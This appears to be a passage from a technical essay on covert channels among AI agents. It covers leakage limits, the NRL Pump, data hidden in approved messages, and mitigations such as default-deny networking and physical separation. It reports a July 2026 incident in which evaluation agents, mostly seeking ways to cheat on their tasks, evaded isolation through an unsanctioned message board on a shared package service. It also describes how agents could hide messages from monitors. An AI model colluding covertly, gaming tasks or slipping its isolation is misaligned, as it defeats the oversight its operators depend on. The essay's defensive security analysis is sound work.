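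They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement capacity. A designer would decide how long a leaked message may be, how quickly it may leak, and how accurately. For the convoy, accuracy matters because an adversary can act on a probable answer. If a channel leaves someone at the port 70% sure that the convoy sails on Tuesday, that may already be enough for them to wait for it there. The criterion has no standard values, so an officer would have to set them for each kind of secret.

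Even a strict limit on bits says little about harm if the sender can choose which bits to leak, as Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out. A faulty program might leak three random bits of report 2, which would almost certainly be worthless. An agent that understood the report could use the same three bits for the sailing day. According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

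- The sender doesn't choose information strategically.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is too small for the most harmful fact available.

This is a conceptual argument without experiments, but the convoy shows why it is plausible. The first condition is hard to guarantee because the analysis agent's job is to identify the most important fact in a pile of documents. The second is doubtful because anyone interested in a convoy would want to know when it sails. That leaves the third, which requires the total leak to stay well under 2.8 bits for as long as the day is secret.

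### The NRL Pump

Messages from the low side to the high side can also leak secrets. Suppose the port sends schedule updates to the SECRET network. The port's computer needs an acknowledgement of each update so it can resend any that are lost. If a program on the SECRET network can delay the acknowledgements, it can send information down to the port through their timing. Without acknowledgements, as with a data diode, the port can't tell whether an update has arrived.

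Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, proposed a compromise. They worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), so the device is usually called the NRL Pump. It sits between the two sides and handles an update as follows:

1. The port sends the update to the Pump and waits.
2. The Pump stores the update in a buffer that has room for n messages.
3. After a random delay, the Pump sends the port an acknowledgement.
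4. The Pump separately passes the update to the SECRET side. It deletes its copy when the SECRET side acknowledges receipt.

The port therefore receives acknowledgements from the Pump, not from the SECRET side. This protection weakens if the buffer fills, because the Pump then can't accept another update until the SECRET side removes one, so the SECRET side controls the timing again. To prevent this, the Pump matches its average delay to the SECRET side's recent response times. The port then sends updates about as fast as the SECRET side can take them, and the buffer seldom fills.

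Kang and Moskowitz drew the random delays from an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the maximum were, say, two seconds, a SECRET program could send an unmistakable signal by delaying an acknowledgement for three seconds.

Let t be the shortest time in which the port can get an acknowledgement. The upper limits on the timing channel's capacity are

ordinary link: 1/t

Pump: 1/(nt).

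The Pump therefore reduces the worst case by a factor of n, the size of its buffer. For example, if t is 10 milliseconds, the limit is 100 bits per second for an ordinary link and 1 bit per second for a Pump with a buffer of 100 messages. That rate would pass the Orange Book's test but is still enough to leak the sailing day in three seconds. With a buffer of 10,000 messages, the leak would take almost five minutes. Reducing the limit to 2.8 bits a week would require a buffer of over 21 million messages.

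These figures are worst cases, and a real program would probably leak information more slowly. Moskowitz and Kang argue that the Pump makes it very difficult to send even a tiny message quickly, because a program has to spend time filling the buffer before it can signal clearly. But part of the capacity result depends on their judgement. They analysed several ways of exploiting the Pump but left for later work a full analysis of one, in which the SECRET side manipulates the average delay.

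The Pump adds almost no delay when nobody is misusing it. If the SECRET side slows down, the Pump slows the port's acknowledgements too, whether the cause is a malicious program or a busy computer. Limiting all acknowledgements to an acceptable covert rate instead would delay legitimate traffic all the time.

Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, in *The Pump*, trace more than ten years of the device's history, during which the laboratory designed and built it.

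Random noise can slow other systems much more. Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a database that keeps copies at several levels and accepts an update only if every voting user agrees. A SECRET user can signal an unclassified one by refusing. The system could obscure the signal by making each voter refuse at random with probability p, but with 15 voters, an update that no one deliberately refuses would then need an average of 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts. That is about 5 attempts when p is 10%, 28 at 20% and 211 at 30%.

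### Hidden encodings in approved messages

The Pump controls only the timing of acknowledgements, so it can't stop an agent from hiding information in a message that a guard allows to travel down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that data can be hidden among valid data in effectively unlimited ways. A guard that handles complex data types can reduce the capacity of these channels but is unlikely to eliminate the risk of someone taking data out.

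This is a particular problem for short conclusions. A photograph or formatted document can hide thousands of bits, and even the tug record, with 3,328 permitted values, can carry about four times the information needed to specify the sailing day. Schroeder de Witt expects sufficiently capable agents to be able to communicate covertly without someone monitoring their messages being practically able to detect it.

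Relying on a better monitor alone would therefore be unwise. Masking is safer where possible, because an agent can't hide anything in a field it doesn't fill in. If an agent that writes to the low side can do its job without reading the conclusion, an organisation can also keep the conclusion out of that agent's context, as FIDES does.

### The July 2026 message board

Agents may not need a hidden code if they can find an open path that nobody checks. In July 2026, OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents to evaluate its models' ability to exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to investigate what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents fully from one another, but that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged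 over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July.

The agents communicated through a shared internal service that supplied their software packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, nobody had explicitly designed the service to isolate its users' activity or stop them from communicating through it. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel. He warned that the main difficulty with such channels is identifying all the kinds of storage a system provides, and a service for installing software is easy to overlook.

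A mediator that checked only the agents' official messages would have missed the board, and labels on those messages wouldn't have helped. Closing this board might not have been enough, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also used others.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined a large set of messages and about 1,300 records of individual agent runs. They warn that their data missed a small fraction of the communication, and that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The totals are therefore approximate, but isolation clearly failed. The incident doesn't show how often agents would use such a path to forward a secret conclusion. These agents were mostly looking for ways to cheat on their tasks, many of which were impossible to complete.

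OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges a related weakness in the network. The workloads had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services and other systems that might provide an indirect way out. Similarly, in the convoy, blocking the analysis agent's connection to the logistics agent achieves little if both can reach a third system that passes data between them.

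### Closing the paths

Removing shared writable resources is the most direct way to deal with the message-board problem. Each agent would get its own copy of the files and software it needs, which the system would delete when the agent finished. Making a shared service read-only may not be enough if it still shows one user what another has been doing. The agents in the OpenAI evaluation could notice one another's package installations before they began communicating deliberately.

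Separate copies take up storage and can become out of date. If each of 1,200 agents needed a full copy of a 20-gigabyte package store, the copies would occupy 24 terabytes. Agents could instead share one unchangeable copy, provided that using it left no trace that others could see. A bigger drawback is that agents meant to work together lose their common workspace and have to message each other through the mediator, which takes longer and may spread restrictive labels.

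Default-deny networking blocks every connection except those on an approved list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends this approach for cross-domain solutions, which should allow only data known to be good. OpenAI was tightening its list of approved destinations when it published its report. For high-risk workloads, it was adding independent controls at two network layers, so that one failure wouldn't let traffic out. Further controls were meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI was isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads could still reach.

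An approved list takes work to maintain because someone has to investigate each new destination, including the other systems an agent could reach through it. If agents requested 50 new destinations a day and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day. In the meantime, some jobs would fail because a harmless website was missing from the list. Administrators might respond by approving broad categories of sites, which would reopen some of the paths they had closed.

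One-way links remove the return path, including the timing of acknowledgements, but they make it hard to coordinate work. Moskowitz and Kang describe an unclassified program that sends a SECRET payroll program a request to calculate an employee's pay and then resets the employee's hours to zero. Without an acknowledgement, the unclassified program can't determine when it is safe to reset them. The system can keep old versions of the hours for the payroll program to read, but it will eventually need to delete some to save space. If the payroll program is running late, the version it needs may already be gone.

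Physical separation goes further by putting agents on different computers with no network between them, which also removes timing channels that depend on a shared processor or disk. The servers that run the language models must also be separate, because heavy use by one agent could otherwise slow the responses another receives. An organisation would need to buy and maintain duplicate equipment, some of which would often be idle.

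People would also have to carry any data the separated agents needed to exchange. If the analysis agent and the UK agent were on separate computers, a courier could take the sailing day from one to the other on a memory stick. The transfer might take hours, and the memory stick would be another unchecked path unless someone inspected its contents and labels on arrival.
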